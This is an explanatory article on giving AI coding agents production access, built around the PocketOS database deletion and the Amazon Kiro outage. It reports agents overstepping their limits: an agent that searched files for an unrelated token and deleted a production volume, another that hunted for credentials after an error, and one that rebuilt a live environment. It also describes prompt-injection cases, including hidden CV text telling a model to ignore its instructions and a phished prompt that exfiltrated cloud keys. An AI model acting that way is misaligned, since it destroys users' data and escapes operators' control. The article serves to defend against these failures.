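# AI agents with credentials and access to production systems: isolation and human review

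## How an AI agent comes to act on a production system

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the commands and service calls the model writes. This means a model that only produces text can edit files, restart servers or delete records, whereas a chatbot's text is only shown to a person. Companies use agents to write and test software, and some now let them work on production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that the company's engineers routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

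The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reported that it warns organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent with valid access can do serious damage without an attacker being involved, even when every component around it works as designed.

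### One request, from instruction to changed database

A developer might type, "Clear out the customers we made for the trial." *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent typically handles such a request. The runtime, which is the software surrounding the model, sends the model a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's request. If the model returns text in the form of a tool call, the runtime parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a fixed number of steps.

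In this case the model writes one line:

`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DELETE FROM customers WHERE plan = 'trial'"`

Here `psql` is a program that sends commands to a database, and `DATABASE_URL` is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to the programs it starts. This one holds the database's address, an account name and a password. The password is a credential, a secret that a service accepts as proof of identity. The runtime passes the line to the shell (the program that runs typed commands), the shell fills in the variable, and `psql` connects. The model doesn't need to see the password for this to work.

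The database server checks the password and whether the account may delete rows from that table. Both checks succeed, and the server deletes 4,112 rows. It returns the count to the model, which reports that the trial customers have been removed. The command is identical whether the variable points to a staging copy, where the deletion does no harm, or to production, where it deletes the records of every real customer on a trial plan.

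The request doesn't include the reason for the deletion, and the server has no way to check it. Access control has generally worked this way since long before agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a guard at a door who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows, and a vault whose diamonds can all be taken by anyone with a copy of the combination. The lack of a stated purpose also makes misuse hard to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that when planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call", meaning an ordinary request to a service from someone entitled to make it.

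### Where the access comes from

Common sources of credentials include environment variables, configuration files and the developer's logged-in session. The command-line tools for Amazon's cloud, for instance, keep keys in a file in the user's home directory. Many tools also keep the developer logged in by storing a token after the first login and reusing it.

An agent started from a developer's terminal usually gets all of this at once because of how operating systems assign permissions. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) observe in *Capability Myths Demolished* that systems based on access lists in practice attach permissions to user accounts, not to individual running programs. The agent therefore has the same permissions as the developer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* presents this as a feature, stating that the company's coding agent can help with anything the user can do from the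 command line. To give the agent less access, somebody has to issue separate tokens and fix whatever breaks when those tokens permit too little.

An agent sometimes has more access than its user. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that runs in a restricted container but can start the company's automated build-and-release pipeline. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so the agent can act on production through it. In another of the paper's scenarios, an AI office assistant with company-wide credentials fetches source code that the user isn't allowed to open.

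Security researchers call this kind of access ambient authority, meaning access a program has because of where it runs, without anyone granting it for the task. Miller and colleagues define it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". In the invented case, the model wrote a command without choosing an account, and the command used the production account because it was already available.

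Goel tested how easily this goes wrong, using an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and four constructed scenarios, each run ten times without a defence and ten times with one. In the scenario where the environment variables contained secrets, those secrets appeared in the output, logs or network traffic of all ten undefended runs. When Goel removed them from the environment, none leaked, and the agent still completed the task every time, which shows that the task didn't require them. Ten runs of one model on a synthetic task can't establish how often this happens in companies, and Goel doesn't claim that they do.

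Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the rule mainly as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error", and only secondarily as a guard against deliberate misuse. That reasoning fits agents well. In practice, applying the rule means limiting the scope of each credential, which is the set of actions and resources it permits. A token might allow an agent to read one table for an hour, or to do anything in the account indefinitely. British government advice, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, is to prefer temporary credentials and to revoke raised access once the task is complete. Scope largely determines the blast radius, the most damage that one mistaken or hijacked action can do. The company PocketOS lost its database to an agent whose token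 permitted far more than the work required.

### The confused deputy

Even under least privilege, a program can use its legitimate access on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the case that gave this problem its name. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

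The compiler had authority from both the operators and the user, but could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

An agent that reads a stranger's document while holding its user's credentials is in the same position as the compiler, but is also harder to protect. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Unlike a database, which can keep instructions and data apart, a language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, so a sentence in a document may work as a command.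 Filters help, but not reliably. In Goel's experiment, content filtering reduced the runs in which the agent followed planted instructions from nine in ten to five in ten. David C therefore advises developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of such attacks, and also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

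Hardy's idea still works if engineers apply it to the system around the model, rather than to the model itself. If the only credential an agent can reach opens the staging database, no wording can make it delete the production one.

### What sets off a harmful action

A user can cause the harm, through malice or carelessness. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it, which the colleague did. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the file of Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. The prompt looked like an ordinary request from the person Claude was working for, and Anthropic classes the attack as an injection delivered through the user.

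Over-eager initiative needs no bad instruction at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal incident log, in which one agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. An honest mistake looks similar from outside, but here the agent has misjudged what it is acting on. A user said "cancel my job"; the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. (Anthropic does not assign this incident to a cause, and one could argue for over-eagerness.)

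In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a job applicant uses hidden text in a CV to tell the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. If the model can also call tools, the applicant could, at worst, do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

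The remaining possibility is that the model pursues a goal of its own. In a hypothetical case, it switches off logging so that nobody interrupts a project it favours. When Anthropic described auto mode, in the period of its Claude 4.6 models, it wrote that it tests every release for this behaviour but did not see it in practice. Claude models had by then escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, but did so to finish a task someone had set.

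Researchers disagree about how far to trust the agent. Goel's threat model takes agents to be "benign but fallible". Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, arguing that making models resistant to manipulation seems infeasible for the foreseeable future. The stricter assumption takes more engineering, but the designer doesn't have to guess what will cause the agent to misbehave. An agent can't leak a credential it can't reach, whatever the cause, while a filter for planted text does nothing about an over-eager agent.

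### Approval, review and isolation

Action approval means that a person or program allows or refuses a single action before the agent takes it. In the invented case, approval would come between the model writing the `DELETE` line and the runtime running it. The developer would see `$DATABASE_URL` in the command but not the address it stands for, so even a careful approver could allow it. Many approvers are not careful, as users of Claude Code accept about 93% of such prompts.

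In code review, a person or program examines a proposed code change, usually submitted as a pull request, before anyone merges or releases it. Review can catch a faulty deletion script that an agent proposes adding to the product. Code reviewers do not see commands that the agent runs directly, because those commands never become pull requests.

Isolation consists of technical limits, enforced outside the model, on what the agent can read, change or contact. It would have taken effect earlier, by keeping the production password out of the environment or by blocking connections to the production server. The `DELETE` line would then have produced an error message. A legitimate deletion would have failed too, because isolation blocks useful work along with harmful work, and somebody has to configure each exception.

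### Expected loss

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. In symbols, if *p* is the probability that an action is harmful and *L* the average loss when one is, then

expected loss per action = *p* × *L*

and an agent that takes *n* actions a day has an expected daily loss of *n* × *p* × *L*. Approval and review lower *p*, by stopping some harmful actions before they happen. Isolation, narrow scopes and backups lower *L*. The division is a little artificial, since a blocked connection also prevents some harm outright, but one can count a blocked attempt as a harmful action with a loss of zero.

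As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is harmful (*p*), and each harmful action costs $40,000 on average (*L*). The agent then takes 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 harmful actions a day, or one every 20 days on average, and the expected loss is $2,000 a day. If better approval halves *p*, harmful actions occur every 40 days on average and the expected loss falls to $1,000 a day. Halving *L* instead also reduces the expected loss to $1,000 a day, but harmful actions still occur every 20 days on average and cost an average of $20,000 each. Halving both reduces the expected loss to $500 a day.

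The two halvings are equal on paper only because the example takes *p* as known, and in practice *p* is hard to measure. If actions are independent, an agent with a true rate of three incidents in 10,000 actions would still complete 10,000 actions, or 20 days' worth, without an incident about one time in twenty, so a clean run of that length doesn't show that an agent is safe. *p* is also not a fixed property of the model. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases when they can adapt and try 100 times. With the phished prompt, the rate was 96%.

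Suppose the true rate is one in 1,000, ten times the estimate. Harmful actions then occur every other day, and without further limits the expected loss is $20,000 a day. If narrow credentials and frequent backups cap the loss from any one action at $4,000, the expected loss is at most $2,000 a day. The company had originally expected to lose that much without a cap, so the cap offsets the error in its estimate of *p*.

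A safeguard has to match the kind of loss. A backup can restore deleted rows but cannot recall a leaked file, so preventing leaks requires limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data. A cap on each action does not limit the total loss if the agent repeats the action a hundred times before anyone looks, which is why Goel also recommends rate limits and circuit breakers, mechanisms that halt a program after repeated failures.

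## The PocketOS database deletion: a token with too much access

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Railway, a cloud hosting company, hosted its production database. In April 2026, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, when the agent deleted the database in the middle of an unrelated task. No attacker was involved, and Railway's systems accepted the deletion request as they would have accepted one from Crane himself.

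### From a staging task to a deleted volume

Most of the public record comes from a post on X by Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment when it ran into what he calls a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database's files.

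To delete a volume the agent needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the company. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. It then used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to send the token and this instruction:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

In GraphQL, the query language that Railway's API uses, a mutation is a request that changes something. The line identifies a disk by a string of characters, without labeling it as production or staging. The disk held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

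Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Crane's account puts it on Friday 24 April. He posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he also places it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database give the same date. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, written for ABC News, Leib (2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, but he seems to be counting from the post. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April. Its summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, also mentions a 30-hour outage. In Crane's account, 30 hours was the time between the deletion and his post, and by then his customers were working again, with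 large gaps in their data.

The gaps arose because the only backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

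### The agent's explanation

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. Its contrite reply began with a rule against guessing, written in capitals with an expletive. The model wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as a written confession. Landymore remarked in Futurism that Crane's account relies heavily on it.

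The model generated a reply that fit the conversation, which included the deletion and a question from an unhappy user. Live Science points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. A model asked for its reasons will usually give some, whether or not they had anything to do with what it did earlier. The text the model wrote before the call and a log of the files it opened would be better evidence of why it made the call, but Crane's post quotes neither.

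Some of the reply fits other evidence. Crane confirms that the rules it cites are consistent with his project's rules and with Cursor's published instructions to its models. The assumption about staging is also at least a possible mistake. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and the delete command applies to the volume.

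The only evidence that the model actually made that mistake is its own later text. If it did, the deletion was partly an honest error about the target; otherwise, over-eagerness explains the whole episode. The search for a token looks like over-eagerness in either case, much like the token search in Anthropic's incident log.

### What the token permitted

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He writes that nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned him that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a staff member, replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account-wide scope, "the maximum access possible", and that narrower tokens were available.

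Railway arranges customers' resources in layers. An account can belong to several workspaces, a workspace holds projects, and a project has environments such as staging and production. Railway's *Public API* describes tokens whose access follows these layers. The last column of the table below relates each type of token to the PocketOS case.

| Credential | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
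|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Yes; the agent used this kind |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment of one project | Only if someone had issued it for production |
| OAuth (access that a user grants to an outside application) | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Depends on what the user granted |

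Crane claims that customers can't restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. He is wrong about environments, because an older edition of Railway's documentation, the *Public API Reference*, already describes project tokens that work in a single environment. He has a point about operations, because neither edition describes an account, workspace or project token that can only change domains.

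This weakens Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed". PocketOS's custom domains presumably led to its live service, so a project token for managing them would have been a production token. Nothing in the documentation suggests that such a token couldn't delete a production volume. Using one would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but probably not the database the agent deleted.

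Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the choice of scope obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to a token with more access than the job needed. Railway's support forum has examples of this. In *API token doesn't work*, a user called kkeril ran the first test query in the documentation and got the error "Not Authorized". The query asks for the user's name and email and works only with an account token, and the replies pointed kkeril towards one. About two years earlier, a user called pascal, who had struggled with a project token, was told to "feel free to use an account token" and answered that he would rather have a scoped one.

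Abdelwahab promises another look at how customers create tokens. For agents, he recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses a common standard for linking AI tools to services. Railway had announced it on 23 April, and Crane objected that it used the same authorisation model as his token. With the MCP server, the user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share, and no token file stays on the machine. Railway says these access tokens expire within an hour and that permissions come in viewer, member and admin levels.

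Such a connection would have been much safer than a long-lived account token in a file. Abdelwahab argues that an agent can't "go rogue" through it, because it offers only a fixed set of tools. Whether that is true depends on which tools are in the set and whether the user has shared production. Railway also advises agents working in a user's terminal to use its command-line program instead. Logging in to that program saves a session on the machine, where another agent could find it, just as it could find a token in a file.

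Short token lifetimes also help against human intruders. In October 2026 Railway disclosed that an outsider might have read environment variables its customers had stored. Railway invalidated the API and project tokens created before the incident, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026), an article for Prisma, a database company that was inviting Railway's customers to switch. If those tokens had lasted only an hour, most would have expired without Railway's intervention.

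### Two routes to the same deletion

Crane would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion if he had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Railway queued dashboard deletions and emailed a link for cancelling them, but its API erased volumes at once. Railway had documented the API's behavior, warning that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

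A customer had run into the difference eleven days before PocketOS did. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had two volumes attached to the same database service, used `volumeDelete` to remove one, and picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The thread ends without an offer of recovery. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so a person apparently made much the same error through the same gap.

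Abdelwahab explains the gap by saying that programs expect an API to run the commands they send once they have authenticated, and that automated release pipelines depend on this. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the company's delayed-deletion logic. The older design makes some sense if a person wrote the script in advance and intended what it does. But an agent often writes its request seconds before sending it, perhaps without anyone reading it first.

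Within a week, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that deletions through the API would now be soft deletions too. In a soft deletion, Railway marks data as deleted but keeps it for 48 hours. A reply in the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* describes the volume as "effectively frozen" during this time. Workspace administrators can restore it from an emailed link.

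The delay causes some problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer needed five attempts to work out that the deletions had succeeded, because Railway reported success while the volumes remained in place. An agent could misread the same message and look for a more forceful way to delete the volumes.

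### Why the backups seemed lost

Crane found that his recent backups had disappeared along with the volume. He blamed Railway for storing them on the same volume as the data, and quoted a caveat that is still in Railway's *Backups* documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Customers can schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, and Railway keeps the daily ones for six days, but one command to wipe the volume deletes them all.

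According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked lost. Deleting the volume through the old route set off a cascading delete, which removes a record along with those that depend on it, so the backups no longer appeared in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even if the customer hasn't set up backups. It has since added a delay before backups are deleted. Abdelwahab doesn't say which kind of backup the recovered data came from.

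Cooper and Crane both say recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's announcement dated Monday, perhaps because of a time zone difference, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

It took about two days to get to that point. Crane writes that he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes and that Cooper replied it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. A usable copy existed throughout Saturday, while his customers were reconstructing bookings by hand, but Crane didn't know about it and couldn't restore it himself.

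### Which safeguards would have worked

Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion. Crane had put safety rules in his project's configuration, and Cursor supplies its own, but both reach the model as text, which it may or may not follow. The rule the agent quoted most fully in its reply prohibits destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, so it didn't literally cover a request to a hosting company. Cursor also advertises guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might damage production. It isn't clear whether they were switched on or why they didn't stop this call, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

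A better model might not solve the problem either. Crane points out that he was already using Anthropic's flagship. Three months later, a Russian security site reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

A token that excluded either the production environment or volume deletion would have prevented the loss. With a staging token, the agent's request would have returned an error. The agent might then have kept searching, so this protection also requires that the agent can't reach a broader token. A credential proxy deals with that problem by holding the token outside the agent's environment and adding it to the agent's requests. A classifier that blocks searches for credentials might have stopped the agent a step earlier.

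PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but they didn't protect production because the account token worked in both and the delete command didn't specify an environment. Moving production to a different Railway account would have prevented a staging credential from accessing it. But Crane's token was for managing domains, and if those domains had moved to the production account, the token in the file would have been a production token. Separate accounts protect production only if production credentials also stay off the machine where the agent runs.

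A confirmation step could have prevented the deletion, depending on who had to confirm. Crane wants one that an agent can't complete by itself, and his suggestions include typing the volume's name, a text message and an email. Typing the name wouldn't meet that standard, since an agent with an account token can look it up. A message to Crane's phone would have left the decision to someone who knew the task involved no deletion.

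Approval inside Cursor would have been a weaker version of the same check. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor prompted anyone to approve the command. The word `volumeDelete` in a staging task might have alarmed an attentive approver, but the identifier would not have shown that it belonged to a production disk. Requiring confirmation by text message would also disrupt ordinary automation, because a release pipeline that runs at night would have to wait for someone to reply.

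Delayed deletion would have made the loss reversible, but the database would still have gone offline on Friday afternoon because the volume is frozen during the grace period. Crane noticed almost immediately and could have restored it himself from the emailed link, which would probably have cut two days of disruption to an hour or less. A company that had closed for the weekend would have had to read the email by Sunday afternoon to restore its database this way.

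The delay also applies only to the deletion of whole volumes. In a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad described how a command run inside a production database had deleted its tables. The volume was intact, so there was no volume deletion to undo. The customer cited Abdelwahab's article and asked for a disaster backup, but was told that those safeguards cover events in Railway's infrastructure. Railway could not reverse a command run inside the database unless the customer had set up backups.

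The deletion at Replit, another AI coding company, in July 2025 seems to have been of this second type. The Information reported that Replit's service "deleted the contents of one of [a customer's] databases without permission". As at PocketOS, the agent had working access and nobody had authorised the deletion. But a grace period for volumes wouldn't have helped, because the agent emptied the database rather than removing it.

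Independent backups cover both types. A backup is independent here if the credential that can delete the data can't also delete the backup. Docrocket-mad suggested that Railway supply a service that regularly exports the database to Amazon's storage. Those backups would be independent as long as the storage key isn't in another file the agent can read. With a daily export, PocketOS could have restored its data on Friday and lost at most a day of bookings, compared with the three months missing from its old backup. Backups can still be incomplete, and Antipov reports that those in the Claude Opus 5 case saved only part of the data.

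## The Amazon Kiro outage: an agent with an engineer's permissions

Unlike the PocketOS agent, which had to find a token before it could delete anything, an agent at Amazon in December 2025 already had the permissions of the engineer using it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had launched the coding agent, Kiro, that July, and its engineers were using it on live AWS systems. In mid-December, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers their cloud spending, went down in one of the two AWS regions (groups of data centres) in mainland China.

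### What Amazon confirms

The Financial Times made the outage public in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro to make. The agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

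In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon confirmed which service was interrupted and in which month, but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The company called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said that no customer had asked about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. The deletion and the reported length of 13 hours therefore rest on anonymous sources. Amazon disputed other parts of the article in detail, so its silence on these two claims is mild evidence that they are right.

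The newspaper's sources also linked a second outage to Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

The Financial Times's and Amazon's accounts differ less on permissions. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those extra permissions may have let the change skip the usual approval, but Amazon hasn't described what the engineer's role allowed.

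Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. If so, somebody either authorised the deletion or had configured Kiro to act without authorisation. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the latter.

### How an agent inherits permissions

A role in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. An engineer who takes on a role receives temporary credentials, which the tools in that session use to sign requests. An agent started in the same session signs with the same credentials, so AWS accepts any request from the agent that it would accept from the engineer.

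A company that lets an engineer delete a production environment expects the engineer to know that customers depend on it, to hesitate, perhaps to ask a colleague, and to answer for the result afterwards. These expectations make it reasonable to grant the permission, but software can't check them, so they aren't part of the access role. An agent given the same role gets the permission without the engineer's judgement.

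A separate identity for the agent would change both what it can do and what the log records. In this invented example, an engineer called Maria starts an agent to work on a support ticket:

| | Agent runs as Maria | Agent has its own role |
|---|---|---|
| Read production logs | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the staging copy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete the production environment | Allowed | Refused |
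| Identity in the audit log | `cost-admin / maria` | `cost-agent / ticket-5127 / started by maria` |

An investigator who has only the shorter log entry can't tell whether Maria typed a command or an agent wrote it, so they have to look for the agent's own records. With the longer entry, the company can count the agents' mistakes and compare them with people's. It can also revoke the agent's role during an outage without locking Maria out.

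Giving the agent a separate role with the same broad permissions would improve only the log. Somebody could misconfigure that role too, as happened with the engineer's. The agent must also be unable to use Maria's own session, just as the agent at PocketOS should have been unable to use the stray token.

### If a person could have done the same damage

Amazon argues that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

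The point about manual action is sound. In 2017, one overly broad removal command started an outage of S3, Amazon's storage service. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), the lesson Amazon drew was to "bound what any single command can do". Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, and that such access needs peer review, "AI or not". If one request under a role can take a service down, an engineer could still do so by mistake even if Kiro were banned.

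Coincidence is a stronger claim. In terms of expected loss, the role limits the damage (*L*) whoever uses it, while the operator affects how often harmful actions occur (*n* × *p*). A person could have deleted the environment, but we can't infer from this that an engineer repairing a cost-reporting tool would have. Many would have tried a smaller fix first, although rebuilding an environment from scratch is an ordinary repair when nobody depends on it.

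Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its reply didn't include counts of changes made by agents and by people. Its critics don't have those figures either, and two incidents are too few to establish a rate. If the reporting is right, each side has identified a real cause, because the outage required both the excessive permission and the agent's decision to use it.

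After the outage, AWS added peer review and staff training in the use of its AI tools, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. A company would sensibly tighten access after a purely human error too, so The Decoder's point that the timing of the safeguards is awkward for Amazon is a weak objection. The training is harder to reconcile with the idea that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence.

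### The retail outages and the new review rules

In March 2026 the dispute spread to Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a six-hour failure on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document for a meeting on 10 March named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, reported that the reference was deleted before the meeting.

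Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have".

In this incident the tool gave advice and a person acted on it, the reverse of the reported sequence in December, so narrower credentials for the agent would have made no difference. A reviewer who asked where the advice came from might have caught the mistake, and a narrower role for the engineer would have limited the damage.

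NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two of the outages. On 2 March the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's Q tool was partly responsible, so this is presumably the incident with the outdated wiki. The outage on 5 March led to a far larger loss, 6.3 million orders. It was caused by a production change that somebody deployed without following Amazon's existing formal documentation and approval process.

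News reports describe two new sets of rules for Amazon's retail business, in addition to the one AWS adopted after the Kiro outage. Fortune (2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, planned to require senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon had always had ordinary code review, as The Decoder notes, but a separate approval for AI-assisted work would have been new. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset", in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important retail systems.

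| Rule | To whom it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access | AWS staff with production access | Amazon confirms it |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level retail engineers | Reported; Amazon denies it |
| Two reviewers, a documented approval and automated checks | Engineers changing about 335 critical retail systems | Reported from internal documents as temporary |

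Amazon denied "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". That denial is compatible with the reported 90-day reset, which depends on which system a change affects, not on whether AI helped write it. Such a rule is also easier to enforce, because a release pipeline can identify the system but would often have to rely on the author to disclose the use of AI.

Engineers also respond to what their employer rewards. Jacobs reports that Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least weekly. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November 2026 Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

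### What the second person has to see

Under two-person review, someone other than the author must examine and approve a change before it takes effect. The retail reset calls for two reviewers in addition to the author. Review works to the extent that the reviewer and the author make different mistakes. Suppose one change in 100 is harmful and a reviewer misses a quarter of the harmful ones. One change in 400 will then be harmful and still be approved. If the reviewer reads only the author's summary, and the summary repeats the author's mistake, the rate stays close to one in 100.

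A reviewer in December could have learned almost nothing from a request headed "Repair Cost Explorer". The reviewer would have needed to know that the repair meant deleting and recreating a production environment, who depended on that environment, how long the rebuild would take and whether anyone could reverse it. The reviewer would also have needed the agent's evidence that a rebuild was necessary. For agents that diagnose faults, tianpan.co proposes that every claim carry a citation an engineer can verify in under thirty seconds. The approval must apply to one exact version of the change, because otherwise the agent could revise it afterwards.

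People are poor reviewers of their own work because they reread it with the same assumptions. An agent that has mistaken production for staging, or has read planted instructions, still has the mistake or the instructions in its context when it checks the change. If it also holds a credential that can approve changes, it can approve its own with another tool call, so that credential has to be kept where the agent can't reach it.

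Giving the agent its own identity creates a loophole in the review process. If the agent submits a change under its own name and Maria, who gave it the task, approves it, the review system counts two parties although only one person has looked at the change. To close the loophole, the system has to treat Maria as an author of everything her agent submits.

Most of the delay from review is time spent waiting for someone to look. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer takes two hours on average to respond. One reviewer then adds two hours, and two working one after the other add four. Two who receive the request at the same time add about three, because the change has to wait for the slower of them. This last figure assumes many short waits and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The waits grow if agents produce changes faster than people can read them.

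Waiting a few hours for review matters little for a planned change, but it prolongs an outage. Companies therefore often keep an emergency route that lets one engineer act immediately, with a colleague reviewing the action afterwards. An agent running with that engineer's permissions could use this route too, unless the company specifically excludes agents.

### Reviewing a change and approving a live command

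The reviewer of a pull request can run tests, ask questions or request a new version before anyone applies the change. Someone approving a live command is making a decision about a running system that may already be failing. The command runs within seconds, and its effect depends on the state of the system at that moment. For example, deleting a server is harmless while another one is carrying its traffic, but causes an outage if that other server has just failed. If Kiro sent its deletion directly to AWS, as the reporting implies, there was no code change to review.

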